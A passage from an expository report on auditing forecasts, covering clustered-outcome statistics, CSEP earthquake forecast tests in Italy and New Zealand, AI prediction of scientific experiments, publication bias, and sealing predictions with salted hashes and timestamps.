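In their *Supplementary material*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues count 214 target earthquakes in only 89 forecast cells between January 2009 and September 2010. Many were aftershocks of the same few earthquakes, so they aren't 214 independent checks on a model. The same problem arises when an AI model answers ten questions about one laboratory's experiments.

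To see how much evidence is lost, take N predictions whose outcomes each have variance v, in groups of m. Outcomes in the same group have correlation r, and different groups are independent. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each group has m variances of v and m(m−1) covariances of rv, so:

Variance of a group's total = mv + m(m−1)rv = mv[1 + (m−1)r]

Adding up the N/m groups and dividing by N² gives:

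Variance of the overall average = (v/N) × [1 + (m−1)r]

For independent predictions, the variance would be v/N. The linked predictions are therefore worth a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

Effective sample size = N / [1 + (m−1)r]

If 500 predictions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they are equivalent to 500/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 500/2.8, or about 180, independent predictions. An auditor who needs 250 independent predictions to tell 90% from 85% would need about 700 correlated predictions like these.

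Adding more questions to the same groups soon stops helping. If predictions within a group have a correlation of 0.2, 50 groups can never provide more information than 50/0.2, or 250, independent predictions, however many questions each group contains. A question setter should therefore look for new laboratories or proteins before writing more questions about the old ones.

The auditor can estimate the correlation by measuring how much more the group totals vary than they would if the outcomes were independent. In California, 579 earthquakes would fall inside the ETAS model's 95% range only if the model's variance were about 3.8 times the Poisson value. A reasonable model can therefore fail the test if the auditor ignores clusters.

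### Stable rankings but poor calibration in Italy

CSEP launched its Italian experiment on 1 August 2009. In the first round, researchers submitted eighteen five-year and ten-year forecasts to the centre in Zurich (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010, *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*). *Prospective CSEP Evaluation of 1‐Day, 3‐Month, and 5‐Yr Earthquake Forecasts for Italy* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) found that the best five-year models drew on faults and historical earthquakes. *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues) supports that result with a ten-year test that began in 2010. The best models in that test used more than 100 years of earthquake records and information about faults, and the rankings stayed stable over the ten years. However,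 no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) examines the calibration of Italian short-term models. Every day, each model gave the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each of 8,993 cells over the next seven days. The paper compares three individual models and two weighted averages of them over 5,514 days.

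The test sorts the forecasts by size and pools neighbouring ones until the average observed count never falls as the forecast rises. For a calibrated model, the observed averages should match the forecasts, apart from chance. The LM model mostly stayed within the 90% range expected by chance. The other two models, and the weighted average that Italy's public forecasting system uses, often fell outside it. The weighted average's small and moderate forecasts tended to be too high, and its large ones too low.

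The public system runs every midnight and after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more, according to Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*. Someone who took its forecasts literally would tend to underestimate the danger when it was greatest. The test data begin in April 2005, more than four years before CSEP's Italian experiment, so at least some of the test must be retrospective, which is more likely to have helped the models than hurt them.

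The weekly forecasts also overlap, so each earthquake counts towards seven of them. Brehmer and colleagues' total of 1,834 observed events is 7 × 262, which implies only 262 separate earthquakes. When they compare two models, they allow for the overlap by estimating the variance of the daily score differences as:

γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(6)]

Here γ(0) is the ordinary variance and γ(k) is the covariance between score differences k days apart. This is the same correction as for groups, applied to neighbouring days. Brehmer and colleagues also show that the T-test, CSEP's usual test for comparing models, estimates the variance incorrectly, so its p-values are unreliable, although it still ranks the models correctly.

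### Changing rankings in New Zealand

The New Zealand centre had 235 target earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2008 to 2017, 49 of them mainshocks and the rest aftershocks. Rhoades, Christophersen and colleagues (2018), in *Highlights from the first ten years of the New Zealand earthquake forecast*, report that all the five-year models forecast far too few earthquakes and failed the Poisson number test, but that all of them passed when only mainshocks were counted.

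The centre ranks models by information gain per earthquake, which is essentially the average difference between two models' log scores. A gain of 0.7 means one model typically gave the observed earthquakes about twice the probability that the other did. A model that spread earthquakes evenly across the country had a gain over the national hazard model of about 0.7 in 2008–2012 and about −0.05 in 2013–2017.

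Most of this change came from a sequence of earthquakes around Canterbury, which began with the magnitude 7.1 Darfield earthquake in September 2010. The region had been quiet, and the sequence supplied 54 of the targets. The national model was also designed to forecast only mainshocks, so it was bound to do badly on aftershocks.

The ranking of the models with three-month updates also changed. One family, EEPAS, treats smaller earthquakes as possible warnings of larger ones. None of its versions significantly beat a simple map of past earthquakes up to the end of 2012, but all of them did from 2013, with gains of about 0.6. These results are less certain than they look because their significance was measured with the T-test that Brehmer and colleagues criticise. Rhoades and colleagues conclude that a result from one period may not be repeated in another, even if it is based on many earthquakes.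 One sequence contained 54 linked targets, so the effective sample was much smaller than the number of earthquakes.

### When the official outcome changes

In the first 24 hours after the Darfield earthquake, New Zealand's real-time catalogue contained six aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more. When analysts finished processing the data about 18 months later, it contained 20. As with FluSight's hospital data, a model's score could depend on which version of the catalogue the resolver used.

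In 2012, GeoNet, which produces the catalogue, changed its software. The new system gave small earthquakes lower magnitudes, and GeoNet temporarily withdrew the first few months of data after noticing location errors. The testing centre's connection to the new catalogue worked correctly only from September 2014 to August 2016. As a result, the centre processed no forecasts in real time after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of November 2016.

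The centre responded by rerunning the five-year and three-month tests with the best catalogue available at the end of 2017. It had time to rerun the one-day models only for selected periods, including the three months after Kaikōura. In that rerun, an ETAS model overestimated the number of aftershocks by about 20%, and the STEP models by a factor of about three.

Rerunning the tests with a better catalogue was sensible. For the five-year forecasts, which were fixed, it corrected only the outcomes. But the one-day and three-month models also use the catalogue as input, so the rerun could give them better data than they would have had at the time. The rerun after Kaikōura is therefore weaker evidence of live performance than the original Canterbury forecasts, which the centre made with the incomplete catalogue.

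A registry should save the input data along with each prediction. It should also name two versions of the outcome data in advance, such as the first release and the version two years later, and publish scores against both. Its rules also need to cover small ambiguities. Brehmer and colleagues had to correct earlier scores because some earthquakes fell exactly on the boundary between two cells.

### Testing very small probabilities

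Large earthquakes matter most, but too few occur for a strong test. For the Californian models that forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, the two comparison periods contained seven and six target earthquakes. An auditor would have the same difficulty testing an AI model's prediction that a serious accident has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1−p)ⁿ. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%:

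(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1−p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without an event, the true probability could still be as high as about 3%. An auditor needs about 3,000 trials without an event to support a claim of "under 1 in 1,000", or about 4,750 trials if one event occurs.

Even a true claim can easily fail this test. If the actual probability is 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no event in 3,000 trials is only 22%. Linked trials also provide less evidence. If the 3,000 trials come in groups of ten that always have the same outcome, they count as only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 1 in 100.

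Exposing a badly overconfident model takes far fewer trials than supporting a low risk estimate. In the earlier example, a guardrail puts the risk of harm at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. In 300 independent trials, the chance of at least one harmful event is 95%, compared with 3% if the estimate were right. An auditor could usually catch this error with 300 trials, but would need 30,000 without a harmful event to support the claim of "under 1 in 10,000".

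Earthquake models can fail just as quickly, because a single earthquake that a model rules out is enough to refute it. Confirming a model takes much longer. Schorlemmer and colleagues write that testing the long-term behaviour of large earthquakes in a single region may take decades or centuries. They suggest using global data, which shortens the wait by adding more regions. This works only if the regions are similar enough to pool, and a model can do very badly in a region that seemed quiet, as happened in Canterbury.

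### Who used the results?

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer wrote in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya* (2024) that it could seem "unclear if anyone is actually making any use of CSEP results in practice". The criticism is significant because Schorlemmer was also the lead author of CSEP's 2018 review. That review listed several uses, including public forecasts in Italy and New Zealand. Rhoades and colleagues also describe how CSEP's models became part of the hazard model that informed the rebuilding of Christchurch.

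The two accounts partly cover different things. Most of the uses concern aftershocks and smoothed maps of past earthquakes, which CSEP can test well. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer worry more about the largest earthquakes, which matter most for building codes. In California's main hazard model, forecasts of large earthquakes depend on how the model treats faults, and Schoenberg and Schorlemmer know of no case in which CSEP influenced that part of any hazard model. They still defend CSEP as a gold standard for statistical testing and expect practitioners to adopt its results slowly.

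They also object that the usual scores count a forecast of a magnitude 3 earthquake as much as one of a magnitude 7. To correct this, they propose Q, which is the model's average forecast rate at the times and places of the largest 5% of earthquakes, divided by its average rate overall. *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025) applies Q to the Californian models. A version of STEP ranked first in 2012, second in 2014 and last in 2017. The 2017 ranking was based on one large earthquake out of 18, so these changes in rank are weak evidence about the model.

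Q also rewards exaggeration. Suppose two areas have a 60% and a 40% chance of having the next large earthquake. A model that assigns those probabilities has an expected Q of 1.04, but a model that assigns 100% to the first area has an expected Q of 1.2. A registry can avoid this problem and still give important questions more weight by using a proper score and fixing each question's weight before anyone knows the outcome.

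## AI predictions of laboratory and social-science experiments

Scientists can't run every experiment they think of, so a model that predicted the results would help them choose which ones to run. Users of a restricted scientific model would often ask it to predict experimental results, so predicting experiments is a closer test of such a model than predicting weather or earthquakes. Most tests so far have been retrospective.

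### Knowing which experiments are predictable

Researchers at the data company Scale AI and several universities published *SciPredict* in April 2026. It has 405 questions from 33 sub-fields, half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Specialists looked for papers published after 31 March 2025 that reported experiments with clear methods, excluding simulations and pure theory. They described each set-up and wrote a question about its result, and other specialists checked the questions. This took 7,380 hours and $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question. An auditor needs 8,000 predictions to check ten probability ranges in each of five fields, and writing that many questions at the same price would cost over $6 million.

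The 15 models, which could not search the web, answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human specialists, who answered questions from their own sub-fields, averaged about 20%. These figures are low partly because only 40% of the questions were multiple choice. The rest asked for a written answer or for a number that had to fall within a range set by specialists. The humans did worst in chemistry, where they got 9% right, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

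Models and humans also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The humans got about 5% of questions right when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave.

In a registry, this difference would matter more than the accuracy figures. Suppose, to simplify, that the humans had used only the highest and lowest ratings. To be right 20% of the time overall, they would have given the highest rating to a fifth of the questions. Stating 80% for those and 5% for the others would have given them a Brier score of 0.07. A model that is also right 20% of the time, but whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, could do no better than 0.16, the score for stating 20% every time.

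The models were also more accurate on questions that the humans rated feasible, so specialists on a custodian's staff could improve a model's record by lowering its probabilities on questions that look hard. They could also help by choosing the background information, because relevant facts from earlier papers raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. An audit should therefore give the model only what an ordinary user would supply.

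### An easier test in neuroscience

Models looked much better on BrainBench, a neuroscience test from 2024. Each question shows two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and asks which is real, so guessing would score 50%. The Decoder reports that the models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports 86% for BrainGPT, a model specialised in neuroscience.

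The format probably explains much of the difference between BrainBench and SciPredict. Accuracy fell for almost every model when SciPredict removed the options from its multiple-choice questions, and a scientist planning an experiment doesn't have a list of outcomes that includes the true one. BrainBench is also retrospective, and a model may sometimes spot the altered abstract because it reads oddly, which wouldn't help anyone predict a result before the experiment.

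### Probabilities for biological hypotheses

SciPredict asked for ratings and BrainBench for choices, so neither gives probabilities that an auditor could score. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) asked for probabilities. Most of its authors work at Edison Scientific, which builds AI for research.

A typical hypothesis in the EDB-Bio benchmark is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees the results of up to 16 related experiments, then states the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. The researchers have the result of that test but keep it from the model. The benchmark's roughly 96,000 hypotheses cover the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the genetic variants linked to human traits.

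Igoe and colleagues measured discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen supported hypothesis than to a randomly chosen unsupported one. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.737, both above the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, neither had a significantly better Brier score than the 0.25 obtained by stating 50% every time, because their probabilities were mostly too low, which cancelled the benefit of ranking the hypotheses well.

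The benchmark's design may partly explain this. Igoe and colleagues balanced the questions so that direct tests supported half the hypotheses, although the underlying data are unbalanced. If a model expects most drugs to have no effect on most genes, its starting probabilities would be too low for this benchmark, even if they would be right in a real laboratory. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their discrimination. An auditor who wants to know how a model performs for its users should keep the proportion of supported hypotheses that users would encounter.

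Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model on the benchmark with proper scoring rules. Their best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. They also trained a version on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third. It stayed fairly well calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. On human genetics, it kept only 26% of the full model's Brier performance. A good record in one part of biology is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in another. All of these tests are retrospective and use public datasets, so the commercial models may have seen some of the answers in training, yet their Brier scores were still poor.

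### Social-science experiments

Language models have a longer record in social science, where experiments often consist of showing people a text and asking them questions. *AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each version of the text, and the differences between versions were its predicted effects. These had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and accuracy remained high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

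That is impressive for a 2024 model, but a correlation doesn't test calibration. Doubling every predicted effect would leave the correlation at 0.85 but make the predictions badly wrong. A 2026 paper gives a related warning in its title, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. Simulated people can give realistic answers without reacting to an experiment as real people would.

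*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which test people in everyday settings. The method performed worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so a model's training data may have covered many of them. The 78% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the most common answer would be right.

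The most careful retrospective test so far is economist Eva Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economics experiments whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. This left 862 questions from 21 papers for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares it with GPT-5.1 and two baselines on those questions. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome, which makes different measurements comparable.

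| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Vivalt also asked each model for an interval that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra, the intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results. GPT-5.1's contained only 65%, the only coverage that differed significantly from 80%. With so few papers, though, the data can't rule out moderate miscalibration in the other five models. Predictions with wider intervals tended to have larger errors, so the width gave some indication of which results were hard to predict. These uncertainty estimates were better than any model's in SciPredict, but Vivalt's models were mostly newer and the questions were different.

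Training cut-offs gave Vivalt less protection than a registry would. She excluded papers if any of their findings had become public too early, for example at a conference, and models' answers included claims of remembering results from some of the excluded papers. There were no such claims for the papers she kept, but training data can influence a model's predictions without any such claim. Cut-offs also quickly become later as new models are released. Vivalt lists August 2025 as the end of Claude Opus 4.6's training data, which could therefore include some of the papers behind SciPredict.

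### Forecasts made before the results

The Social Science Prediction Platform avoids this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the results. Its forecasters are people, but researchers could collect a restricted model's forecasts in the same way. One of its 2026 surveys is about a trial of extra unpaid leave at the travel company Trip.com. The trial runs until 30 April 2027.

Researchers who want forecasts describe their study and the outcome they will measure. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* asks them for the survey's closing date, the date they expect to know the results, and at least one key question whose result they will later report. It advises collecting forecasts before the results are known, because researchers who already know the results might choose to ask about unusual ones. The platform also records the time when it collected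 the forecasts, according to *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting* by BITSS, a group that promotes transparency in social science.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but studies with higher average forecasts tended to have larger effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in the study's own field didn't help. Some people did consistently well across studies. By June 2026, the platform had grown to 150 studies and 76,313 predictions.

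More confident forecasters were less accurate, whereas the specialists in SciPredict knew which questions they could answer. These findings may be compatible, because a forecaster may know which questions are easy and still overrate his or her own ability. The platform's standard question asks people how confident they are in their predictions for a whole study, so it largely compares people with each other, while SciPredict compares questions.

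In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) prospectively tested whether explanations improve an AI model's predictions. The model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, predicted how a single change to a machine-learning system, such as longer training, would affect the system's performance. Of the 336 cases, some used data on toxic chemicals, some used 24 other public datasets, and the rest were artificial. The model saw either a description of the case alone, the description with an AI-written explanation of why the change should help, or the description with an explanation from another case. Ning and colleagues locked the predictions before opening the outcomes. However, the experiments were computer runs, mostly on existing data, so predicting them is a much less demanding test than predicting laboratory experiments.

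The tests did not confirm that explanations made the forecasts more accurate. In the toxicity cases, explanations cut the average difference between two forecasts of the same change by about 65%, and explanations from the wrong case cut it by 59%. The average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204. The forecasts became more consistent without becoming more accurate, which is the weakness of the consistency checks that Bengio and colleagues proposed. In a separate, newer test with a sister model, a true clue about the underlying mechanism cut the average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, showing that a forecaster could use good information when it had some.

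On the 24 public datasets, the model's 80% intervals contained only 46% to 54% of the outcomes. The model predicted the direction of the change correctly 63.2% of the time, but always predicting an improvement would have been right 62.5% of the time, a difference of one case in 144. Always predicting no change would also have had a slightly smaller average error than the model's forecasts.

### Turning an experiment into a scorable question

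Suppose a laboratory plans to test whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in cancer cells. A prediction of the result, like the forecast of rain in Montreal, needs an exact rule before a resolver can settle it. Igoe and colleagues' thresholds for drug experiments are a good starting point. They require a change of more than 0.5 in the base-2 logarithm of the gene's activity, and a p-value below 0.05 after adjusting for testing many genes at once. A fall of 0.5 on this scale is a drop of about 29%, since 2 to the power −0.5 is about 0.71.

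A registry entry for an invented experiment could look like this:

| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Activity of the gene in treated cells compared with untreated cells, from RNA sequencing |
| Conditions | Named drug, dose and cell line; 24 hours of treatment; four samples per group |
| Threshold | "Yes" if activity falls by at least 0.5 on the base-2 logarithmic scale and the adjusted p-value is below 0.05; otherwise "no" |
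| Deadline | The laboratory sends its data to the resolver by 30 June 2027 |
| Failed experiment | The laboratory may repeat it once before the deadline if too few cells survive or the sequencing fails a stated quality check |
| Still no valid result | The resolver voids the question and publishes the reason |
| No publication | The resolver uses the laboratory's data anyway |

The number of samples matters because it affects the p-value. A drug could lower the gene's activity by 30% and the answer could still be "no", because four samples were too few to detect the effect. The model has to predict what this laboratory will find, not whether the drug works. The custodian should put the question to the model in exactly these words, or an accurate model could look overconfident.

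Voiding failed experiments is reasonable but can distort the record. If a drug kills so many cells that the experiment fails, the registry loses a case in which the drug had a drastic effect. To address this, the question setter can ask for both the chance that the laboratory gets a valid result by the deadline and the chance of a "yes" if the result is valid. The resolver can score the first whether or not the experiment succeeds, but the second only if it does. An auditor could then check whether the model predicted the failures. The time allowed before the deadline depends on the field, since some experiments take days and others years.

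### How publication bias can flatter an optimist

The rule about unpublished results matters because researchers and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that worked than one that didn't. If a resolver waits for papers to appear, most of the questions that resolve will be about experiments that worked, and a forecaster who knows nothing could get the best score by always predicting success.

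Let q be the share of all experiments that work, a the chance that a successful one reaches print, and b the chance that an unsuccessful one does. The successes make up this share of the published record:

Published share = qa / [qa + (1−q)b]

Suppose 40% of experiments work, and scientists publish 90% of the successes but only 15% of the failures (all invented figures). Successes then make up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09), or 80%, of published experiments. A predictor that gives every experiment an 80% chance of success will look perfectly calibrated on the published ones, even though it overestimates the success rate of all experiments by 40 percentage points.

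A well-informed forecaster can even score worse than a less informed one. Suppose that half of 2,000 experiments have a 70% chance of working and half have a 10% chance, and that the informed forecaster states exactly those probabilities. Of the 800 successes, 720 are published, as are 180 of the 1,200 failures.

| | All 2,000 experiments | The 900 published |
|---|---|---|
| Share that worked | 40% | 80% |
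| Optimist's Brier score | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Informed forecaster's Brier score | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Among published experiments, 93% of those to which the informed forecaster gave a 70% chance of working did work, as did 40% of those to which it gave a 10% chance. The forecaster therefore looks far too pessimistic, even though all its probabilities were correct. A custodian that left out its own failed predictions would distort the record in a similar way, but selective publication can do so without anyone cheating.

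This could easily affect AI models, because they learn about experiments largely from published papers. A model trained on that record might learn that 80% of experiments work. A test built from published papers, such as SciPredict, would then tend to confirm that inflated rate. Human forecasters read the same papers, which may be one reason those on the Social Science Prediction Platform overestimate effect sizes.

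Selective publication distorts measures of discrimination less. In the example, publication depends only on whether the experiment succeeded, so the informed forecaster's AUROC is 0.81 whether the auditor counts all the experiments or only the published ones, and the optimist's is 0.5 in both cases. If journals also prefer surprising results, they will publish more of the successes that the informed forecaster thought unlikely, and its AUROC will fall too.

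The remedy is to settle the list of experiments before anyone has results and to get an outcome for every one. An agreement between the Social Science Prediction Platform and the *Journal of Development Economics* helps with this. The journal encourages authors to post their studies on the platform once it has accepted them for its pre-results track, which reviews studies before the data exist. Papers on that track don't need a positive finding to be accepted.

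Even so, outcomes are often missing. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for only 66 of the platform's first 100 projects, perhaps because some studies were unfinished. Vivalt could score only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that AI models had written from the economists' plans. Most of the rest didn't correspond to a unique number in the finished paper. This leaves plenty of room for selection, though it isn't evidence that the economists hid anything, since many of the questions concerned minor outcomes.

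An auditor can at least calculate how much the missing outcomes could matter. Suppose a model gives each of 100 experiments an 80% chance of working, and 53 of the 66 with known results worked, or about 80%. The success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 53%, if the other 34 all failed, to 87%, if they all worked. A registry should publish that range beside the model's score until the missing results come in.

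## Sealed lists from an unpublished research-topic detector

A custodian that keeps its model private may also want to hide the model's predictions until the outcomes are known. Loxyn, a company in Lyon, uses a program it calls a detector to search PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers, for research topics that are about to grow quickly. It sells the resulting lists and keeps the method secret for commercial reasons. It has also sealed six lists to be judged later, under rules that Gracia sets out in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026).

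The detector uses counting statistics rather than a trained model, and it gives no probabilities, so nobody can test its calibration. Like the custodian of a restricted model, though, Loxyn has to convince people who can't run the program. Sébastien Gracia, the preprint's only author, has a financial interest in Loxyn and also sets and resolves the questions.

### What Gracia fixed in advance

Each bet has a frozen date, 30 June of a given year, and the detector should use only what was available by then. It must list exactly twenty topics, because if it could keep adding topics, it would eventually include some winners.

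The rule for success compares a topic's paper count in the third year after the frozen date with its count in the year before that date. A topic succeeds if its yearly count at least triples and reaches 100. It fails if the count falls by 30% or more. For a frozen date in 2025, a topic with 60 papers in 2024 needs 180 in 2028, and a topic with 20 papers needs 100. The rule measures only how much scientists write about a topic, so a passing fashion can succeed.

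About 1.4% of the topics Gracia tracks succeed. The detector first narrows these to a much smaller set of candidates, of which about 20% succeed, and then picks twenty for its list. Gracia compares the list with twenty topics drawn at random from the same candidates. This is a stricter baseline than drawing from all topics, because the random topics have already been through the detector's narrowing step.

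However, the custodian decides which topics count as candidates. Doubling the set by adding topics with no chance of tripling would halve the baseline's score without changing the list. Nothing suggests that Gracia did this, and for two of the bets he has fixed the candidates in advance. But he keeps the candidates private, so outsiders can't judge whether they were reasonable.

Gracia also wrote down three ways to read the results:

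- If a list does as well as the detector did on past years, about 14 successes in 20, the retrospective test was a fair guide.
- If it beats chance, about 4.5 in 20, but does worse than that, the retrospective test was too optimistic.
- If it doesn't beat chance, the retrospective result was an artefact, and Gracia promises to publish that conclusion.

He doesn't state how many successes count as beating chance. If the topics were independent, a random list would get eight or more about 6% of the time and nine or more about 2% of the time, so nine would be a reasonable cut-off. Twenty topics are enough because 14 successes is so far above the 4.5 expected from a random list. But related topics often rise together, as many did during the pandemic, so the effective sample size is below twenty.

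### Why 85 successes prove nothing about the future

Gracia ran the detector on six past years, 2017 to 2022, which gave 120 places.

| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Random choice from the detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Burst detection, a public method, on all tracked topics | 45 | 10 |
| The detector | 85 | 3 |
| Perfect choice from the candidates | 114 | not given |

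Generating the candidates multiplies the success rate by about 15, and selecting from among them multiplies it by another 3.2. Burst detection, which looks for sudden rises in activity, is a useful extra baseline because it doesn't depend on Loxyn's private candidates. The detector had nearly twice as many successes as burst detection and fewer than a third as many failures.

Gracia says this result can't by itself prove anything about the future, because he developed the detector over several months while knowing which topics had succeeded. He measured part of this effect on an earlier version of the test. The best combination of methods found 88 successes when he chose it after seeing the scores, but the same procedure found 82 when he ran it blind.

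He also checked whether trying many methods could have produced the result by luck. He shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best score from all the methods he had tried. The highest was 47, well below 85. This rules out luck in choosing among those methods, but knowledge of the outcomes can affect results in other ways. In September 2026, Gracia found that he had approved a revision of the detector that used data up to 2025 for every past year, so it had judged topics from 2021 using data that showed the later decline in Covid-19 papers. When he removed the later data, the revision did far worse than the version it was meant to improve.

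### The six bets

By then, Gracia had already sealed a list from the faulty revision. He left it in place as bet 2.

| Bet | Frozen date | Sealed | Version of the detector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 June 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Version fixed on 31 August 2026 | Early 2029 |
| 2 | 30 June 2025 | 1 September 2026 | The faulty revision | Early 2029 |
| 3 | 30 June 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Bet 2's version with one change | Early 2029 |
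| 4 | 30 June 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Bet 3's version with one change | Early 2029 |
| 5 | 30 June 2025 | 7 October 2026 | The program that found 85 successes | Early 2029 |
| 6 | 30 June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | The same program with newer data | Early 2030 |

Outsiders won't be able to repeat the final count exactly, because it depends on Loxyn's private conventions. Gracia suggests that they search PubMed for each topic's name and report any difference. A registry should instead choose a count that anyone can reproduce.

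### How to seal a prediction

Gracia fixes each list with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. He uses SHA-256, which turns any file into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. Krägeloh, Bartholomew and Medvedev (2026) warn in *Quantum-resistant timestamping for open science* that even saving a document again can change its hash. The custodian therefore has to keep the exact file.

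It must also be practically impossible to make two files with the same hash. Otherwise, a forecaster could write "yes" in one file and "no" in another, publish their shared hash and later reveal whichever was right. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009), which sealed forecasts of when financial bubbles would end, started with an older hash function, MD5. It added hashes from SHA-256's family four days later because of concern that MD5 was vulnerable.

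A hash hides a prediction only if nobody can guess the contents. A probability stated as a whole percentage has just 101 possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and see which one matches. To prevent this, the custodian adds a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

Fingerprint = SHA-256(salt, prediction)

Gracia's salts are 16 bytes long, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. The custodian keeps the salt secret until opening the prediction. Without the salt, nobody can check the fingerprint, so a registry should treat a lost salt as a refusal to open the entry.

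For bets 5 and 6, Gracia gave each of the twenty places its own salt and fingerprint. He can open one place by publishing its topic, rank, data and salt, while the other nineteen stay hidden. This would suit a restricted model, because the custodian could publish harmless predictions and show the dangerous ones only to an approved auditor. But it would also make it easier for the custodian to open only the successful predictions.

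The last step is to get a date that doesn't depend on the custodian. A website or research archive can supply one, but Krägeloh and colleagues point out that readers then have to trust the site's records. Gracia uses OpenTimestamps, which records hashes in Bitcoin's public ledger. Many independent computers hold copies, so changing an old entry is extremely difficult.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) explains that timestamping has two stages. A server first accepts the hash, which shows only that somebody submitted it. The server later includes the hash in a Bitcoin block, which gives it a public date. In that study, 71 of 76 timestamps had reached a block when the researchers checked, so a custodian should make sure every timestamp does.

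To open the prediction, the custodian publishes the original file and the salt, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint. This method is called commit-and-reveal. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use it in Foresight Arena, where each entrant hashes the round number, all its probabilities and a 32-byte salt together. If a registry requires entrants to reveal their predictions before the outcomes are known, they can't choose which ones to open based on the results. But the predictions are then public while everyone waits for the outcomes, which may be unacceptable for a restricted model.

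### What a seal proves

A matching fingerprint proves that the list existed by the date of the timestamp and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the list is right or that the detector produced it, since a person could have typed it. It also doesn't show how long before that date the list was written. *Timed signatures and zero knowledge proofs* treats protection against backdating and protection against postdating as separate guarantees. An audit mainly needs protection against backdating.

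Readers can easily mistake a date listed in a sealed register for the date it was sealed. In August 2026, Gracia sealed a register of estimates of when certain topics had begun to rise. The estimate for spatial transcriptomics, a way of mapping gene activity in tissue, was December 2018. An email later described a position in the register as having been sealed seven years earlier, but Gracia had calculated the 2018 date from old papers and did not seal it until 2026.

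Outsiders can only partly check the timestamps for the six bets. Gracia timestamped files he calls manifests, which list the fingerprints, and he keeps them private. Anyone can confirm that a manifest existed on 1 September 2026, but only someone with an agreement with Loxyn can check that it includes bet 1. The preprint makes this restriction less important because it prints the fingerprints of all six lists. It is dated 24 October 2026, so its publication fixes the lists more than two years before the first verdict.

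### The many-envelopes problem

A forecaster can seal 1,024 different lists of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, one for each possible combination of outcomes, and one list will be entirely correct. If the forecaster reveals only that list, the prediction will look remarkably accurate and have a genuine timestamp to support it. *How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) describes a version of this called "overissuing", in which researchers register many similar experiments and report only the successful ones.

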